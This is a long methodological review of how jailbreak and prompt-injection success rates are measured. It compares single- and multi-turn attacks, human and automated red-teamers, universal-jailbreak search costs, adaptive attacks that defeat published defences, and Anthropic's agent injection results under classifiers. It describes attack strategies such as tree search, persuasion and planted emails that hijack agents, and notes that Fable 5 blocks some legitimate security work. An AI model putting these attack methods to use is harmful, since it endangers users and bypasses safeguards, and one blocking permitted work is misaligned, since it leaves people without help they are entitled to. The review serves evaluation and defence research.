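The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different requests. The content types with the highest single-turn success rates were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. A model that swears when asked but refuses to help with violence could do badly on the first set and well on the second, regardless of how many turns the attacker had. Cisco's team also chose prompts partly for their high success rates, so neither set represents what ordinary users or attackers send.

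The attacker also got more chances in conversation. Conley and Chang don't report the average number of turns, but conversations in the 2025 study averaged 5 to 10. If GPT-5.4 had a 2.74% chance of failing on every response to every goal, the attempt formula would give a 24.3% chance of at least one failure in ten responses, close to its multi-turn rate of 24.68%. As with GCG's rate, this is an upper limit, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, repeated attempts could produce a ninefold increase even if the model had no special weakness to conversation. Cisco could have checked whether extra attempts explained the increase by trying each single message ten times.

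Attacks on the Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than with single messages, which extra chances can't explain. An attacker with ten turns can open with the same message a single-turn attacker would have sent. If the goals, the attacker's skill and the grading were the same, and a success at any turn counted, the multi-turn success rate could be lower only by luck. Nova Lite's rate was 34.74 points lower, far too large a drop to be luck. Something other than the number of turns must have differed between the tests, and it could have affected the other 12 models too.

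Sampling error is a smaller problem, but the multi-turn rates are less precise than they look. If the 466 attacks were independent, GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% would have a margin of error of about 3.9 points. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 97, the number of conversations, and the margin could be as large as 8.6 points. That would make the order of the models between 11% and 17% uncertain, but the large reversals would still hold.

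Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts, content filters and other software that a finished product might add. As they acknowledge, the 88.30% for Grok is not an estimate of how often attacks on a product built on Grok would succeed. Cisco's summary argues that, since no model is safe in conversation, protection has to come from outside the model, through monitoring and filters of the kind Cisco sells. Cisco's commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but the study did not test whether such protection works.

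### What a matched test would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of conversation, a tester would give the same attacker the same goals and the same number of responses from the model, say ten per goal. The same grader would decide whether any of the ten reached the goal. The attacker would then use the ten responses in different ways:

- sending one message ten times, each time in a new conversation;
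- sending ten different messages, each in a new conversation, and writing each after reading the previous response;
- sending ten messages in a single conversation.

Comparing the first two would measure how much the attacker gains by adapting, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the model seeing the earlier exchange. Cisco's design also changes the requests, so it can't separate these effects.

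The budget and the grading have to be the same because multi-turn success rates are very sensitive to both. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. Success rates against GPT-5 ranged from 24.1% to 81.1% when each attack used its original budget and grader. When they limited every attack to ten interactions and counted a success only if three graders agreed, the rates ranged from 7.6% to 25.2%, and the attacks ranked second and last swapped places.

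A tester can also control what happens within a conversation. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) placed the harmful step at chosen positions in a series of office tasks, which lets testers study the effect of position separately from the effect of the request.

### Compressing a conversation into one message

If the content of an attack matters more than the number of turns, the attack should work about as well in a single message. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using 537 conversations in which human experts had jailbroken a model. They merged the user's messages from each conversation into one message, using three fixed formats, and sent both versions to four models.

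| Model | Original conversation | Merged, one format at a time | Merged, best of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the merged messages beat the conversations on every model, but the merged version had three attempts there and the conversation had only one. When each format is compared separately, the merged message did better in six of the 12 comparisons and worse in the other six. It did better in all three formats on Mistral 7B and worse in all three on Llama 3 70B, so the effect of merging also depends on the model.

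This is still a serious objection to reading Cisco's gaps as a weakness to conversation itself. If the turns themselves had caused a large gap, merging them into one message should have removed most of the attacks' power, and it did not. The turns may somewhat affect how harmful the answers are. When Ha and colleagues counted only responses with the maximum harmfulness score, the original conversation drew them more often than the merged message in ten of the 12 comparisons. GPT-4o mini gave such responses to 31.7% of the conversations and to between 15.6% and 22.9% of the merged messages.

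The experiment has two limitations that matter for designing safety tests. Each conversation had succeeded against some model before Ha and colleagues merged it into a single message, so the human experts had already used the back-and-forth to find out what worked. An attacker may still need a conversation to discover an attack, even if a single message is enough to deliver it. Ha and colleagues also replayed the original messages without adapting them to the new model's answers, which removes one of the main advantages of a live conversation.

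An older experiment supports the view that splitting up the same text changes little on average. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, wrote attacks that they could send either as one message or over several turns, and labelled 382 results by hand across eight models. The attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as one message and 24.1% over several turns.

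Models differed in ways the averages don't show. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only when sent in pieces and 8.3% only when sent whole. On GPT-3.5, none worked only in pieces and 33.3% worked only whole. These percentages may come from very few attacks, since 41.7% and 8.3% match five and one out of 12. Some attacks would also succeed in only one format by chance.

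### When the earlier messages matter

In a public contest with cash prizes, people tried to trick an AI payment agent into sending money to forbidden recipients. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, sending either the whole series of messages or only the last one.

Nearly all of the full series' advantage came from one kind of attack. Under one payment policy, the full replays led to 113 forbidden payments, and 111 of them came from 103 attempts of the same kind. Most other kinds gained little or nothing from the earlier messages. Forbidden payments were rare overall, with 140 in 76,842 runs under the three policies that allowed only approved recipients, so other differences would have been hard to detect. Uchibeke's company sells software that authorises such payments, though its business doesn't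 obviously benefit from this finding.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) provides evidence that context matters more broadly. In its simulated conversations, nearly all of the models' first responses were safe, but by the eleventh turn only about 45% were. Each figure is the share of safe responses at that turn, so the decline doesn't come from counting more attempts. In longer conversations, the simulated user's messages became safer after 30 to 40 turns, but the models' responses did not recover to match. Something besides the latest message was apparently affecting the responses, although the study does not conclude that accumulated context is the only cause.

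### Same goals, different results

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, used the same 132 harmful goals in their single-message and conversation tests, which removed one of the main faults in Cisco's comparison. They either stated the whole goal in one message or had a model play a user who worked towards it in steps. In conversation, the rate of harmful outcomes rose from 0% to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini, from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.85% to 86.36% for Llama 3.1 8B.

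These increases are large, but Guo and colleagues had selected or rewritten the goals so that each would naturally need at least three stages of work. Their result applies to projects of that kind and probably overstates the gap for a request that fits in one message. Their three models ranked in the same order in both conditions. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models look much less safe in conversation for some categories of harm, but its test was built from conversational attacks that had already worked on other models.

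*Helpful to a Fault* found that models can change places even when the tasks stay the same. It used 44 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, and gave partial credit for each part of a task that the agent completed. The tasks arrived either as one message or through a simulated user who could try up to five strategies, each in a separate conversation. The multi-turn score is the best result from any strategy. The comparison also included an older multi-turn attacker, designed for chatbots without tools. Higher scores mean more harmful work done:

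| Model | One message | Conversation, attacker built for agents | Conversation, attacker built for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 2.2 |

The chatbot attacker did worse than a single message on all five models. A multi-turn rate can therefore be lower than a single-turn rate just because the attacker is badly suited to the task. This may also explain the results for Amazon's Nova models, although Cisco's attacker did well against several other models.

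Gemini 3 Flash scored highest for harmful work when given one message. Its score hardly changed against the attacker built for agents, while the scores of Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly doubled and passed it. The gaps between Gemini and Qwen in both conditions are probably too large to be sampling error. But each model was tested with up to five conversations and only one single message, and extra attempts alone can reverse a ranking, as with models X and Y. A fairer test would also allow five attempts with single messages.

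## Who does the attacking: automated search, experts and different evaluators

In 2024, most developers of jailbreak defences tested them with automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced human red-teamers with six automated attacks on four such defences, all built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The red-teamers did better against every defence.

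### People against programs

Both sides tried to reach the same 240 harmful goals. In the automated column, a goal counts as reached if any of the programs reached it.

| Defence | Automated attacks combined | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |

CYGNET looks safer than RR against automated attacks, but it did almost 19 points worse than RR against human attackers, a gap too large to attribute to luck with 240 goals. This rank reversal means a buyer would choose a different model depending on which results they used. If people had just been stronger attackers who raised every success rate by a similar amount, the order would have stayed the same.

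The automated results behind this reversal come from two laboratories, so they are not a matched comparison. CYGNET is a closed model, and Li and colleagues took its 0.0% from a paper by its makers instead of running the attacks themselves. That figure covers only three of the six attacks. The missing attacks did not cause the reversal, since one of the three included reached 5.4% of goals on RR by itself, but other differences between the laboratories' tests may have contributed. The three defences that faced all six attacks in the same laboratory ranked in the same order against people and programs, but the automated results were a poor guide to the size of the gaps. RR and LAT were four goals apart against the programs and 57 apart against people.

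In Li and colleagues' comparison, the human and automated attacks also differed in more than who carried them out. The programs attacked in a single turn, while the red-teamers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the red-teamers' successes took more than one turn. Up to three people tried each goal, each for up to 30 minutes. However, two of the programs could use the model's internal workings, which the red-teamers couldn't see. Ha and colleagues later merged 537 human conversations from the study into single messages, and most of those messages still worked on other models. So the red-teamers' advantage may have come less from the conversation itself than from what they learned during it.

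Ranking the defences by attack time instead of success rate changes the order again. Successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes on RR and 16.5 minutes on CYGNET, so CYGNET appears harder to break. This average excludes failed attacks, so a defence that stopped every slow attack would seem quick to break.

Being good at jailbreaking is also different from knowing the subject. Li and colleagues tried to remove a fifth model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then had their red-teamers try to recover it. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues lifted the time limit. The red-teamers still beat the combined programs by 25.6 points. But they reached a smaller share of goals than on any of the other four models, and a biologist might have found much more.

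### Random and expert-guided attacks

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, kept more of the procedure fixed when it tested four leading models for its *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. It collected 67 known jailbreak techniques. A program combined them at random into 1,000 complete attacks, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 combinations. FAR.AI tested every model on both sets, using the same requests and graders.

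FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks, which it defined as single reusable attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. The five fields were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per field, then on 24, and dropped it from a field if it succeeded on fewer than half.

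| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert's set was half the size of the random one. The share of attacks that were universal rose from 6.3% to 77.0% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46.2% on Gemini. By this measure, Gemini looks 3.5 times as safe as Grok in the random results but only 1.7 times as safe in the expert-guided ones. But the odds that an attack was universal rose about 50-fold on Grok and 47-fold on Gemini, so expertise helped about equally against both and did not change which model looked safer.

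Random and expert attacks also tended to succeed in the same fields. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five fields, the rank correlation between random and expert success rates was 0.93. The *AI Security Leaderboard* takes this as evidence that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, without finding new kinds. That is probably right for these attacks, but the design made this result likely, because the red-teamer had to use the same techniques as the program, spread evenly over the same 23 basic types, and did not tailor the attacks to any model. The red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study could invent an approach and change it after each response, so FAR.AI's stable ranking is only weak evidence against the reversal found in that study.

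Even with the same operator, the comparison between two models can depend on the field. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

### Cost to find

The leaderboard's headline measure is the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each figure is the money spent attacking the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Gemini's is 4.8 times Grok's because the search found fewer universal jailbreaks on Gemini (a factor of 3.5) and cost more to run (a factor of 1.4). The second factor depends on what each company charges for access, so a developer could improve its score a little by raising its prices.

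An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and would stop after finding it. FAR.AI therefore also models someone who picks attacks at random, tries each on eight requests, and tests it on 103 if at least half succeed. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times D.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt and $\bar s$ is the average chance that an attack survives the first screen. $N$ is the number of attacks in the pool, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests. $D$ is at least 1 and grows when the successful attacks are near-copies. If an attempt costs two cents, a tenth of attacks survive the screen, one in 50 passes both tests and none are near-copies, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts on each of 50 attacks and spends $17.50.

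The dollar figure depends heavily on the choice between the two measures. In cyber, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives the average cost for Grok as $24, while the model of a single attacker gives $206. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting that FAR.AI tried. All the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would spend.

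### What a zero can support

If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal. This is a useful limit on what an attacker can expect from a short random search. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so about 300,000 combinations could still be universal. The 500 expert-guided attacks were not a random sample, so finding no universal jailbreak among them gives no similar bound.

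The *AI Security Leaderboard* gives the same lower bound on cost, $14,200, in all 12 cases where FAR.AI found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure seems to reflect the size of the search more than each model's robustness. The bound also stays the same if the attacker skips the first screen and tests every attack 103 times. Under the formula, dropping failed attacks after eight attempts should make the search much cheaper, as it did wherever FAR.AI found something. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight.

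A model can also score zero when attacks came close. An attack that succeeds on 70% of requests doesn't count as universal, though it would be very useful to a criminal. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that its automated graders had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and miss the threshold. The graders can't always have missed that many, given the ten universal jailbreaks found on Grok 4.3. FAR.AI argues that these errors don't affect comparisons between models, because the miss rates for Grok and Gemini were similar. But the responses it checked from Claude and GPT models contained no real successes, so the graders' miss rate on those models is unknown.

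Finally, these tests contained no harmless requests, so a model that blocked everything in all five fields would get a perfect score. With no jailbreak applied, Anthropic's interface blocked all of FAR.AI's requests to Fable 5 before the model could answer. Blocking can be right for requests about weapons, but in cybersecurity it also affects legitimate users. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block some routine work by security professionals, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's systems.

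### The same model under a different evaluator

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) found many harmful responses from Fable 5. The first version of the paper, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), appeared in June and used a majority vote of three models to grade responses. The current version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), requires four of five models to agree and adds the newer Fable 5.1. Programs carried out all the attacks, which targeted 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, from hate speech to malware.

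| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

In tree search and iterative refinement, an attacking model reads the target's responses and revises its approach. In the persuasion attacks, the attacking model rewrites each request once, without seeing any response. The figures for iterative refinement cover only some of the goals, because Franco did not complete those runs.

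Tree search's success rate on Fable 5 was about 140 times that of fixed templates, but the rates are calculated differently. Tree search gets one result per goal, however many messages it sends, while each of the six templates counts as a separate attempt. If the templates' 17 successes were all on different goals, tree search succeeded on about 23 times as many goals (393 against 17). About half of tree search's successes came in its first round, when it had few or no refusals to learn from, so extra attempts probably explain part of the remaining advantage.

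Tree search did 12 times as well as persuasion on Fable 5, but only slightly better than persuasion on Fable 5.1. Some or all of this change may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and it may have been better at persuasion. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attack families by similar factors, and that the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Franco has not run the newer attacker on Fable 5, which would settle the question.

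### How both reports can be true

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5, and Franco recorded 620 harmful responses from it. These results are compatible, mainly because the two evaluators counted different events. Franco's programs could use a new attack for each goal, whereas FAR.AI required one attack to work on most of a field. If tree search reached 393 goals with 393 different attacks, none of them had to be universal. A single successful jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch, such as the one SecurityWeek reported and Anthropic disputed, would not have contradicted FAR.AI's finding either.

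The studies also tested different topics. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, where tree search and persuasion together succeeded in 21.7% of attempts, but FAR.AI didn't test misinformation. Both studies covered cyber, where tree search reached only four of Franco's goals, or 0.6%. Fixed templates almost never worked on Fable 5 in any category. The studies roughly agree where they overlap. In August, F5 (2026), a security company with its own index, also placed Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

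Opus 4.8 better illustrates what the choice of attacker can hide. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on it either, in cyber or any other field, so its leaderboard method can't distinguish Opus 4.8 from Fable 5. But in Franco's cyber category, tree search succeeded on 11.4% of goals against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5. Iterative refinement succeeded on 18.5% of goals against Opus 4.8, and fixed templates on 0.5%.

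Franco concludes that Fable 5's lead under tree search comes largely from declining more often. Fable 5 responded to 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, against 91% for Opus 4.8. Among tree-search attempts that got a response, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lower overall rate is still a benefit, because an attacker who gets no answer has failed. The rates for answered attempts also compare different sets of prompts, because the two models didn't answer the same ones.

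Results could also depend on how a product handles a blocked request. Anthropic says Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 when its classifiers detect cyber use. If Opus 4.8 had answered those requests in Franco's test, we would expect Fable 5's cyber rate to be closer to 11.4% than to 0.6%. Franco's connection may have returned an empty response instead, in which case the low rate would not carry over to a product that passes the request to another model.

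### Fixed and adaptive attacks

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which, unlike adaptive attacks, don't change in response to the target. Franco's tree search is adaptive in this sense, but it applies the same general method to any model. Security researchers often use "adaptive" in a more demanding sense, to mean that the attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, showed the need for such attackers. A tiny change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers published many defences that seemed to prevent this. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences that worked mostly by hiding the information standard attacks relied on and did little to make the classifier itself more robust. They adapted the attacks and defeated these defences.

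In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that language model researchers were repeating the mistake. They retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. They also tested two of the defences on a standard benchmark, where the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and their own adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

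One of the 12 was Circuit Breakers, the defence called RR in Li and colleagues' study. Six general-purpose programs had achieved 8.3% of goals against it, and human experts 51.7%. The adapted program achieved 100%. The tests differed in several ways, so these figures aren't precisely comparable, but they suggest that much of the human advantage in 2024 came from the weakness of the programs.

In part of the retest, human attackers still did better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, they succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%. The human figure pools the results of a contest with more than 500 participants and counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, which is the at-least-one rule applied to people instead of attempts. This is a sensible measure for a defence that thousands of strangers will attack, but it doesn't mean that a typical contestant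 beat the program.

Knowledge of the defence also helped. Against a defence called MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information. Nasr and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. Their rates therefore do not estimate what ordinary attackers achieve, and they accept that filters which fail against such a strong attacker can still stop unsophisticated ones.

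Some of these failures may be cases of Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because several of the developers had trained their defences on known attacks and then reported low success rates for attacks of that kind. But the retests don't establish that the fixed tests were ever a good guide to robustness.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model takes a lot of resources. It is feasible for a handful of requests, but not for 1,500 attacks across every model and field. A team that concentrates on one model at a time can do more. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Davies described two years of such work with most of the leading developers. Davies's team uses "universal jailbreak" for a method that gets accurate help throughout a harmful process, which may take many exchanges with the model. The team had found one for every frontier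 model it tested, although better safeguards had made the search much harder.

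## Prompt injection rates across products, attempts and safeguards

The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. For example, an agent might obey a planted email and forward the user's private messages. Anthropic reports how often prompt injections succeed in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new Claude model. One card can contain dozens of success rates for the same model.

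### Opus 4.6 in February 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers agents that write code, call tools, browse the web, or operate a computer through its screen as a person would. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, supplied the attacking program for coding and computer use. These are the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts, and without added safeguards:

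| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, original attacker | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Browser use | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% |

The last two columns have different units, a share of attempts in the first and an at-least-one-in-K rate in the second. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, though VentureBeat's description of a 0% success rate "across 200 attempts" could suggest 200 in total. The other models' coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits the 40 scenarios in Anthropic's later coding tests, so the 0% result probably comes from about 8,000 attempts.

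VentureBeat also wrongly described the computer-use result as what happens when the same attack moves to a different system. Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker because the previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0% with thinking in the original computer-use test. Opus 4.6 scored 0% against the original attacker too, so much of the jump from 0% to 78.6% between the two products is due to the change of attacker.

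### A few vulnerable scenarios

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would reach 78.6% after only eight attempts and 99% after 24. The chance of all 200 attempts failing in a given scenario would be about one in $10^{17}$. But Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, so all 200 attempts apparently failed in three scenarios. The successes must have been concentrated in the other 11.

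Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) has a more extreme case. In computer use with thinking, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. The formula would predict at least one success in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all 15 successes were in a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. The average would therefore understate the risk for a company whose use of the agent resembles that scenario.

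All attempts in a scenario can fail because the model reliably detects the injection or because the attacker never found a good approach. Gray Swan's program refines its attempts, so they aren't independent, and a poor start could waste many of them. The rates alone don't show which explanation applies.

The number of attempts also affects whether Opus 4.6 looks like an improvement over Opus 4.5. With one attempt, the stronger attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 28.0% of the time against Opus 4.5. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against each model.

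Few real attackers could make 200 refined attempts. To refine an attack, they would need to see how the agent responded, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can send one email to a thousand people without refining anything. The one-attempt rate then gives the share of those people's agents that the attacker should expect to hijack. If the rate were 0.2%, that would be two agents.

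### What safeguards and thinking change

Anthropic adds classifiers to many of its products. These separate programs inspect what an agent reads and flag suspected injections. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, the classifiers cut the rate of successful injections from 17.8% to 9.7% for one attempt, and from 78.6% to 57.1% within 200 attempts. They stopped almost half of the successful single attempts, but protected only three of the 11 vulnerable scenarios against an attacker with 200 attempts.

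A safeguard also has to limit false alarms, as well as stop attacks. In browser tests of Opus 4.6 without thinking, attacks succeeded in one of 389 scenarios with Anthropic's old safeguards and in three with the new ones, but the new safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic. Judged by attack success alone, the update looks slightly worse, although a difference of two scenarios could easily be chance.

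A test run with strong safeguards may no longer measure the model itself. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) based its headline on a prompt injection rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic ran those scenarios with auto mode on, which combines the injection classifiers with another program that blocks dangerous actions.

| Model, with thinking | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken in auto mode |
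|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

Without auto mode, Mythos 5 was far more vulnerable than Opus 5, but with it both models got the same perfect score, so the result is mostly due to auto mode. That is good news for people who use auto mode, since an attacker has to get past all of its protections. But the score is weak evidence of how well Opus 5 would resist attacks in other software. Even with auto mode, having no successful attacks in 129 scenarios means that attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence.

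Thinking can change how the models rank. In February's computer-use test with one attempt and no safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of the three models when thinking was on (41.8%) but the lowest when it was off (19.0%, compared with 20.0% for Opus 4.6 and 35.4% for Opus 4.5).

For Opus 4.6, the effect of thinking also depended on the test. Thinking helped slightly in computer use, but on Agent Red Teaming, a set of tool-use scenarios run by Gray Swan, it raised the attack success rate within 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%. Anthropic couldn't investigate why, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's responses secret. This secrecy protects the score by stopping developers from training against the test. The increase may not mean much, since the test has only 19 scenarios.

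### Joining the cards into a trend

Three of Anthropic's 2026 cards give prompt injection rates on Gray Swan's benchmarks: 21.7% for Opus 4.6 in February, 2.0% for Opus 5 in July and 1.0% for Fable 5.1 in September. These rates look like a twentyfold improvement in seven months.

The first figure comes from a different test and is for 100 attempts, while the other two are for 15. Anthropic introduced a new benchmark with Sonnet 5 in June because Claude models had been scoring near the maximum on the old one for several releases. The new one, Indirect Prompt Injection, builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed. The competition had 464 participants, 13 models and more than 272,000 attacks, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). For the version in the July card, Gray Swan used 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks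 that had worked well across several models.

In that version, Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time at one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported rates of 0.4% and 4.8% for the same Opus 5. Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It had also tested Opus 5 with Anthropic's blocking classifiers on, and these classifiers pass some requests to an older model.

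The September card reports rates of 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on the same attacks, nearly a fivefold difference. The fall from 2.0% to 1.0% between the two cards therefore understates the improvement. In other cases, comparing rates from different cards could exaggerate an improvement, and a reader who has only the headline rates can't tell which has happened.

The 1.0% is also imprecise because it rests on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The true rate per attempt could be a third of the observed rate or more than twice it, and the small number of scenarios adds further uncertainty.

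The September card also corrected an earlier error, in which Gray Swan had labelled some runs of the newest models "without thinking" when thinking was on. In July, Opus 5 had seemed about equally robust in computer use with and without thinking, as attacks succeeded in 0.54% and 0.39% of attempts respectively. The September rates were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without, a twentyfold difference that the labelling error had hidden.

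A model's ranking can differ between tests in the same system card. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark, but on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests, the model scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

### When another model answers

Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, falls back to Opus 4.8 when its classifiers block a request about cybersecurity. The September card was the first to include these fallbacks in its prompt injection results, because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave the blocking classifiers on.

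Fallbacks made little difference on Gray Swan's benchmark, but they largely determined the results of the coding test. For that test, Gray Swan ran its earlier attacker and then a new one trained for longer on more varied attacks. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on. "Probes" are the classifiers that check for injected instructions.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
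|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Probes change the order again, putting Fable 5.1 first, because they cut the rate for Opus 5 by four fifths but the rate for Sonnet 5 by only one fifth. These differences would matter little against a persistent attacker. Within 200 attempts, the stronger attacker broke all 40 scenarios on Opus 5 with or without probes. With probes, it broke 36 on Fable 5.1 and 35 on Sonnet 5.

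Most of the results in the Fable 5.1 row come from Opus 4.8. In the earlier attacker's test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. In the stronger attacker's test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were on those requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826.

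Those clean results don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that Opus 4.8 received. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Gray Swan also trained the coding attackers against earlier Claude models and then ran them unchanged on the new ones. If those earlier models included Opus 4.8, the attackers were trained against it but not against Fable 5.1.

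The earlier attacker broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios on Opus 5 with thinking in July and 27 in September. Fallbacks probably also explain much of this increase, because Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the September requests.

Whether to include the fallback in the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Someone choosing a coding agent should include it, because Opus 4.8 may end up reading the planted text. A researcher studying whether Anthropic's training made the new model more robust needs results from that model alone.

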